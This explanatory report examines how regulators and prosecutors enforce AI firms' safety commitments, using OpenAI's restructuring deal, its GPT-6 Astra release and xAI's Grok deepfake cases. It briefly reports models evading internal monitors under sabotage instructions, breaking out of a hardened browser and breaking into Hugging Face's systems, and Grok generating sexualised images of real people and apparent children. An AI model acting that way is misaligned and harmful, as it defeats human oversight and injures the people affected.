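# How prosecutors and regulators enforce AI companies' safety policies as models advance

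## AI companies' safety policies and who can enforce them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety policies that describe how they test their models, which risks would delay or stop a release, and how they protect users. The most detailed policies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which statutes define by the computing power used to train them. Companies wrote the early policies before any law required them. Since 2025, state attorneys general, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criminal investigators and regulators abroad have begun to hold companies to their policies. An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. The FTC is the federal agency for consumer protection and competition. Most of the law these officials use is much older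 than chatbots, though there are now a few AI statutes as well.

### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a company's published document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a fairly typical example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations of an internal Safety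 Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees these decisions, but no public body has a vote in them.

Frameworks differ in how firmly they bind the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it describes the goals in the company's safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The change makes enforcement harder, because it is much easier to compare a company's conduct with a promise than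 with an aspiration. The version of 8 July 2026 was the fifth that year, so anyone alleging a breach must first establish which version applied at the time.

A system card is the report that a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings under the framework "with each frontier model release". In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admits that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to commit sabotage. Such admissions protect a company against the charge that it hid a known weakness, but the statements in a system card are also factual claims that others can check. Companies also revise cards after publication. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and lists amendments to its card dated 22 and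 29 September (OpenAI, 2026).

Usage policies govern customers. OpenAI prohibits them from using its services for threats, terrorism, weapons development and other harms, and *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company enforces the ban. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them in context, and OpenAI closes the accounts of users who commit serious violations. Its child-safety measures include parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's and adjust the settings. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

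The wording of the rules on when to alert the police has changed the most. In 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, the policy said that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, between the two versions. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not contacted the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary added that the company would refer the same account under its revised criteria.

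### One commitment in practice

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the late summer of 2026 is an example of a safety framework in use. The framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In either case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

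On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and strengthened the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

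Outsiders can verify that OpenAI's threshold finding, new safeguards and release came in the right order, but it is harder for them to verify that the company kept its promise to halt development. OpenAI had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Whether that satisfies the framework depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical standard, and the evidence for that date is in the company's internal records. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of this indicates a breach, but it shows why officials who want to test such a promise soon need a legal power to demand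 documents.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The oldest way to enforce a safety policy is to treat it as a public statement. A company does not have to promise anything about safety, but if it does and the statement misleads customers, consumer-protection law applies as it would to a claim about any other product.

A statute can also make a company's safety policy legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with SB 53.

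The top cyber tier in OpenAI's statutory document repeats the Critical threshold from its voluntary document almost word for word. The statutory document also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, but it has no instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. A statute applies directly to this softer commitment. The instruction to halt development is stricter but appears only in the voluntary document, so an enforcer would probably have to argue deception to enforce it.

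The last route is an agreement with the state. In 2025 OpenAI accepted safety conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it changed its corporate structure. A consent order, which is a settlement that an agency or court makes binding, works similarly. These agreements simplify enforcement because the enforcer only has to show that the company broke a term, not that any customer was likely to be misled.

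### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and each state has a similar statute. Florida's directs courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of Section 5. California's also prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so a violation of another statute can support a claim.

Deception has three elements, which the FTC (1983) set out in a policy statement that it still applies:

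- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances;
- materiality, meaning that the point is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

If an AI company's website says "We test every model before release" and the company releases a model with no tests at all, the claim is false and the case is easy. The case is harder if the company runs an hour of automated checks, then releases the model while longer tests for hacking and weapons knowledge are still running. The claim is then literally true, but a reasonable customer may take it to mean that the company finished its safety tests before release. When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A footnote excluding "minor updates" might not protect the company, because the FTC considers that fine print can fail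 to correct a misleading impression. The FTC also judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, and parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager will read this claim differently from security engineers.

Materiality would be the easiest element for the FTC to establish, because the agency presumes that express claims are material and generally presumes the same of claims about safety. It also does not have to prove that any customer was actually deceived or that the company intended to deceive, so an honest mistake in the company's marketing can be enough.

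The company would have some real defences. The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and "we care deeply about safety" probably qualifies, although the FTC once refused to excuse "electronic miracle" as a description of a television antenna. Stated hopes are also hard to falsify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls structured safety arguments an "aspirational north star", and it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to follow a goal described that way. A company might also argue that a technical framework written for researchers and legislators is not advertising. The FTC (2016) acknowledges that it considers whether speech is commercial, but the argument would be weaker for a sales page that cites the framework. Deception law bears hardest on companies that make precise promises, which gives their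 lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer.

A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company said about it. The statutory test, as the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers sets it out, has three parts. The practice must do consumers substantial injury or be likely to, they must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. If the same company's untested model proves harmless and was never likely to hurt anyone, releasing it was not unfair, though the website may be deceptive. If the company ran every test, saw that the model coached distressed users towards self-harm, and released it anyway, the release may well be unfair even though the website is truthful. Users could not have inspected the model, which helps the FTC show that they could not reasonably avoid the injury. Weighing the injury against the benefits is harder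 when the product has hundreds of millions of satisfied users. Applying the test to remote catastrophes, the main subject of safety frameworks, is harder still because a company can answer that a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance is not "likely".

### Who can act, and in what order

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws, and California's attorney general also enforces SB 53. The FTC enforces Section 5 nationally. Regulators abroad apply their own statutes to companies that do business in their countries, and the FTC can use its investigative powers to help them in consumer cases. All of this is civil enforcement. The enforcer seeks court orders, money and changes in conduct, and normally has to prove that its claims are more likely true than not.

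Prosecutors handle criminal enforcement. The FTC has no criminal jurisdiction, as Dynamis LLP's *Federal Trade Commission* notes, but it can refer cases to the Justice Department. A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious crimes, the defendant's state of mind. If a company sincerely claimed to test all its models, but one team had skipped a model without telling anybody, the FTC could still bring a deception case. A federal fraud charge would fail because it requires intent to defraud. Prosecutors do have stronger investigative tools, including grand juries and, with probable cause, search warrants. They can also seek prison sentences for individuals, while a convicted company faces fines.

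Civil cases tend to move through the steps below, though officials skip some and change the order of others.

| Step | What it compels | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of inquiry | Nothing; the company may decline to answer | Nothing |
| Preservation demand | No answer, but a company that then destroys relevant records risks court sanctions or an obstruction charge | A realistic prospect of a case |
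| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | Documents or testimony | Legal authority, and a request that is relevant and reasonably definite |
| Cease-and-desist letter | Nothing by itself; it warns of a lawsuit | The official's own view that the conduct is unlawful |
| Lawsuit | A response in court and an exchange of evidence | Grounds to allege a violation; to win, proof that it is more likely than not |
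| Temporary injunction | The company must do or stop something while the case continues | Usually likely success and a risk of irreparable harm |
| Settlement or consent order | Whatever the company agrees to | The company's consent |
| Civil penalty | Payment | Proof of a violation for which the law provides a penalty |

The first step with legal force is the subpoena, a term news reports use loosely. When the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices, it must instead use a civil investigative demand, which is similar but can also require written answers to questions. The FTC warns businesses to respond in a reasonable and timely manner "or face legal consequences", but it cannot enforce the demand on its own. A company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court for an order, and the company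 is in contempt only if it defies that order.

Officials need very little evidence to open an investigation or issue a subpoena. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC's demands for reports, the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. An investigation is therefore not a finding of wrongdoing, and an official may issue a subpoena without believing that a violation took place. JD Supra's *The Art of Responding to an FTC CID* notes that the demand is only a first step and that the agency may close the matter without further action. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public usually learns of one only when the company discloses it or the agency decides that the public interest justifies a statement.

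The FTC can file a case only if it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law or has broken it. At that stage, the violation is still only an allegation. The agency can bring the case before its own administrative law judge, with appeals to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals, or it can go directly to a federal court for an injunction. The administrative route can end in a cease-and-desist order, which, unlike a cease-and-desist letter, binds the company, generally 60 days after service. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction has to predict the outcome before hearing all the evidence. Federal courts ordinarily ask whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether irreparable harm is likely in the meantime, and whether the balance of hardship and the public interest favor an injunction. Some state laws don't require the attorney general to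 prove irreparable harm.

Penalties depend heavily on who is suing. The FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim under Section 5 alone, whereas California's consumer statute allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the total grows quickly if a court counts every user as a separate violation. Many cases settle before a court decides on penalties. In an FTC settlement, the company can accept an order without admitting liability, and the agency takes public comments for 30 days. Once final, the order binds the company, and each violation of it exposes the company to a civil penalty in federal court, even though no judge has ruled on whether the original promise was deceptive.

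## The agreement that let OpenAI restructure, 2025

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware rest on charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit controlled. When OpenAI proposed ending that control, the attorneys general of both states could challenge the plan in court. They agreed not to in return for commitments, several of them about safety.

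### Why two attorneys general had a say

A state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries because they are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue directors who neglect their interests, as a company's shareholders can. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents them because OpenAI incorporated in Delaware.

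California's attorney general supervises charitable assets and makes sure that charities follow their founding documents. This authority covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. In December 2024, a deputy to Attorney General Rob Bonta cited clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that make its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", KQED reported in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

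### From a child-safety letter to a deal

OpenAI published its original plan that same month. A public benefit corporation would run the business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and fund work in health, education and science, but would no longer control it. Jennings had already opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to go to court. Their *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) sought to halt the restructuring and move the charitable assets to an independent nonprofit.

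On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a change that the Delaware Department of Justice attributes to pressure from Jennings and Bonta. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

Child safety entered the negotiations in September, after news reports linked chatbot conversations to suicides. Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to its board on 5 September, shortly after a broader group of states had written to AI companies about children. According to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's summary of the letter, they reminded the board that the restructuring was subject to their review. They also argued that a charity meant to benefit humanity must first have adequate safety measures to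 avoid harming it, which made the safety of a consumer product a question of charity law. OpenAI could hardly ignore the letter, because Bonta and Jennings might take its restructuring to court. By 23 September, Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's recent actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

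OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. The California agreement is dated 27 October. On 28 October, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely matching conditions, and the restructuring closed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

### The safety terms

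The directors of OpenAI Group may weigh profit in most business decisions, but the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If testers asked for three more weeks with a model while a competitor was about to launch, the directors could not count lost sales as a reason to refuse. They could still refuse if they sincerely believed that an earlier release would serve humanity better, for instance by giving network defenders a stronger tool. The California agreement does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything that the Safety and Security Committee decides.

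That committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It had four members at the time of the deal, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all of its board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive. The committee can demand safeguards and can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The California agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions. OpenAI must show Bonta this contract but has not published it or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

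Under the California agreement, senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission;
- a material cut to the special shares through which the nonprofit appoints OpenAI Group's directors;
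- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also warn Bonta before any material change to the safety committee's authority. Jennings has the same rights to meetings and 21 days' notice, except for the clause about leaving California, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal and AI-policy advocates who campaigned against the restructuring. The California agreement does not require OpenAI to tell Bonta about a planned model release, and it sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident.

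### What a court could enforce

Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes under it. The agreement lists no fines, so a judge would most likely order OpenAI to do what it promised. OpenAI Group has to carry out many of the terms, but the nonprofit is the only party on OpenAI's side. If OpenAI Group broke one of those terms, Bonta would probably have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make its subsidiary comply. Breaches of some terms would be harder to prove than breaches of others.

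| Term | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | The dates of the notice and of the nonprofit's consent |
| A public report on the mission at least once a year | No report by the deadline |
| A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | The membership of the two boards |
| The committee's approval right | The unpublished contract, and records of OpenAI Group acting without approval |
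| Only the mission counts on safety questions | Minutes, messages or testimony showing that revenue influenced a decision |
| Continued measures to reduce risks to teenagers | Proof that OpenAI had stopped taking such measures; weak ones might comply |

A term with a deadline can still be open to argument. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on that board. Delaware required two such directors, and Christiano and Kolter clearly qualify. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP is the nonprofit), which could be read to mean someone already on the board in 2025, though a court would probably not insist on that reading. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, counts the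 term as met.

The rule that only the mission counts is the most important safety term and probably the hardest to enforce, because whether directors have breached it depends on their reasons. Few directors would write down that they cut testing short to beat a competitor. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) urged the attorneys general to make the committee document its reasons when it makes each important decision. The California agreement does not require this.

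The agreement lets the committee stop a release but doesn't require it to. If OpenAI Group submitted a dangerous model and the committee approved it, both might have followed every procedural term. Bonta or Jennings would then have to argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the charity. That would be harder to prove than a breach of the agreement, since courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith.

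Bonta's promise not to object also depended on the information OpenAI supplied, and it no longer holds if OpenAI left out a material fact. Bonta reserved all other rights. Unwinding the restructuring would still be very difficult, because new investors have since put $122 billion into the company. An attorney general who found such an omission would more likely use it to negotiate stricter terms.

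### Objections and the call to reopen the deal

Much of the criticism in October 2025 concerned who would exercise the nonprofit's new powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but noted that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The nonprofit also had a financial reason to favor speed, since it would receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share value rose at least tenfold within 15 years.

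The attorneys general defended the deal. Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets would serve their purpose, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings said a long negotiation had produced a structure with "primacy for safety and security".

The overlap between the boards had barely changed by the autumn of 2026, when nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it does have a safety committee, whose members are part-time. The agreement obliges OpenAI Group to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board has the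 final word, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company that would have to pay.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal on 6 May 2026. It sent the letter during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying their shared vision for the organization. The coalition requested an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the agreement protect those assets from conflicts of interest (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

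One coalition member, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, added that the evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. Proof of that would give Bonta grounds to withdraw the promise not to object, but the coalition's announcement did not identify a specific withheld fact. It relied mainly on trial evidence about executives' personal interests and on messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which the coalition believed cast doubt on the board's independence. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The coalition's requests did not depend on Musk winning, but the verdict did not strengthen them. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* describes a separate request from the coalition for Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The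 coalition says Altman and two other OpenAI leaders own shares in Cerebras.

Bonta does not appear to have answered the May letter publicly or reopened the agreement. In September 2026, he said his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). In November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law on its cover, not charity law.

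### Whether the committee has delayed a model

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, treats this as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the term on halting releases.

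Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, since he was under oath. It is weaker evidence that the agreement changed anything, because the committee already existed in September 2024 and one or both delays may have come before the deal. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee held back, for how long or why. Neither delay can be the one that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra, which came three months after Kolter's testimony. If nobody resisted the delays, the committee has not yet shown that it can stop a release that executives are determined to make.

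Christiano joined both the board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to publish the committee's decisions. The first report was due by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance that September.

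### Whether other AI companies are exposed

No charity controls any other leading American AI developer, so attorneys general cannot use this power against the others. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but that status alone does not bring a company under charity supervision. Only shareholders can sue if the directors of an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation disregard its public purpose. A nonprofit laboratory that trained its own models would be subject to enforcement under its state's charity law, as would a company that tried to buy the laboratory's assets.

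The nonprofit controls OpenAI only as long as it keeps its special shares, and its board may give them up. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the sale would materially reduce the rights attached to the special shares, the nonprofit must notify Bonta at least 21 days before it agrees.

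## xAI's Grok and sexualised images of real people

xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded, makes Grok, a chatbot that can also generate and edit images. People can use Grok on its own or on X, Musk's social media platform, where it has an account that replies to users in public. Around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and the results spread across the platform. Authorities in California, Britain, France and the European Union (EU) opened investigations within weeks. They did not have to find a broken promise first, as an enforcer of a safety framework often would, because sharing such images was often illegal whatever xAI had said about safety.

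### How many images Grok produced

xAI reportedly added image editing to Grok in December 2025, according to The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints*. The company also promoted a "spicy mode" that generates explicit content. One early analysis covered 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). That gives a proportion but no total.

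*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in 11 days. Scaling up from the sample, the group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. This implies that the sample contained only about 100 images of apparent children, so chance alone could make the true figure about a fifth higher or lower. Judging a person's age from a picture adds more error. Because 23,000 is a central estimate, presenting it as a minimum overstates its certainty.

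The estimate also includes sexualised images that are legal. A picture of an adult in a bikini may be humiliating without meeting the legal definition of an intimate image. Musk wrote on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to CyberScoop's *California AG launches investigation into X’s sexualized deepfakes*. His denial did not cover all the conduct California was investigating, which included images of clothed children simulating sexual acts.

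### The first weeks of January

Two French legislators contacted the Paris prosecutors on 2 January, and the prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. On 5 January, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied by the deadline. On 9 January, Grok limited image editing to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse the function, but it remained available.

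Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Bonta announced one in California on 14 January. By 15 January, X had said it was preventing the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to an Ofcom update (2026). IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X said the restriction on "undressing" real people would apply only in places where that is illegal. Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.

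Thirty-five attorneys general from both parties then sent xAI a further letter. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but argued that Grok deserved special attention because xAI had designed some of the behavior as "a feature, not a bug". They asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the US Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*.

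### What California's letter did

A cease-and-desist letter demands that the recipient stop conduct the sender considers unlawful, but it has no legal force of its own. If xAI had refused to comply, Bonta would have had to sue for an injunction. The letter can still help in a later case under a law that punishes only knowing or reckless conduct, because the company can hardly claim that it did not know about the problem.

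Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. The letter told the company to stop creating or publishing sexually explicit images of people who had not consented or who were minors, and to stop helping anyone else to do so. It made a similar demand about any image of a minor in real or simulated sexual conduct. Because the letter covered both creating images and helping others to create them, xAI could not answer it simply by arguing that its users were responsible. Bonta cited four parts of California law:

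- **Civil Code section 1708.86** lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. A law called AB 621 strengthened it from 1 January 2026. Public prosecutors can now sue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" distribution.
- **Penal Code section 311 and the sections after it** prohibit child sexual abuse material. Two laws from 2024 extended the ban to AI-generated images.
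- **Penal Code section 647(j)(4)** makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of a person without consent.
- **Business and Professions Code section 17200** is the state's unfair-competition law, under which violations of the other three can support a claim for civil penalties.

AB 621 is the most useful of these for a case against a company. The Markup reported penalties of $25,000 per violation for websites that refuse to comply within 30 days. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the person in the image suffered actual harm. But the law took effect in the middle of the surge, so images from Christmas week probably fall under the weaker, earlier version.

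### Why the first step was quick

The letter came only two days after Bonta's announcement. Grok had published many of the images on X, so investigators could see them without a subpoena. They also did not need to show how a reasonable customer would have understood a statement by xAI. In a case about a safety framework, an enforcer might have to establish which tests a company ran, what the results were and whether executives ignored them. Most of that evidence is in internal records.

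California's laws still have gaps. Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who represents victims, told The Markup that most protections apply only once someone distributes an image. One of his clients, a nanny, alleges that her employer used her Instagram photographs to make explicit images of her and kept them on an iPad. Because she cannot show that he shared them, she has to sue for negligence or emotional distress. Distribution is much easier to prove when Grok posts an image publicly on X than when a user makes one privately in the separate app.

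The whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, cover employees who report catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people, but not those who report deepfakes. Former X employees told Business Insider that they had seen Grok generate illegal sexual material. Jennifer Gibson, who runs a legal service for technology whistleblowers, told The Markup that they would have had protection in reporting this to the authorities if the law had covered deepfakes.

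Bonta's quick letter to xAI did not lead to a prompt lawsuit. On 17 February, almost four weeks after the five-day deadline, he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He complained that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. He also told Reuters that the company would have to answer for its earlier conduct even if it had stopped. California had still not sued xAI by 23 November, when two other states filed the first state lawsuits over the images. By then Bonta had already sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, as the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced in mid-November, although that case involved complex technical safeguards and the xAI case involved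 images that anyone could see.

### California's AI accountability programme

In the February interview, Bonta told Reuters that the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters did not report the programme's headcount or budget. Its remit is broad. Bonta said it was unacceptable for chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. State officials had also told OpenAI that they had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products after the restructuring. The legislature was considering a bill that would require the attorney general to set up such a programme, which would make it harder for a later attorney general to drop it.

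The Grok investigation needed less technical expertise than most AI cases, at least at first, because a lawyer can recognise a photograph altered to undress someone. Staff who can interpret a company's safety tests would be more useful in a dispute over whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. They could also help in the Grok case if xAI argued that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped determined users.

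### Virginia and Oregon sue over safety claims

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI early in the year and now also owns X. Their complaints allege that SpaceX misled people about Grok's safety and promoted spicy mode without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that xAI and X had falsely told consumers "time and again" that they were protected from abuse.

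The two states returned to the question of what a company had promised, even though their complaints concern images that may themselves be illegal. One advantage of a deception claim is that it avoids part of the argument over who made each image. According to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX says that users who generated prohibited content deliberately broke its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. If that is true, it is a reasonable answer to the charge that SpaceX itself created the images, but a weaker one to a customer who relied on a promise that the safeguards worked.

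Virginia is suing under its Consumer Protection Act and seeks up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). The total depends on what counts as a violation. Jones's office says that X misled millions of Virginians who have accounts. The maximum would be $2.5 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million account holders, but it might be only a few thousand dollars if the court counted each misleading statement once.

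### Britain, the European Union and France

Ofcom is using the Online Safety Act, which regulates how platforms manage illegal content and does not require Ofcom to rule on individual posts. The Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. This duty resembles a promise in a safety framework to test a model before release, except that Parliament made it compulsory. Ofcom could prove a breach fairly easily if X's assessment is missing or dates from after the change. It would be harder to prove that X had an assessment but took inadequate steps to prevent illegal images.

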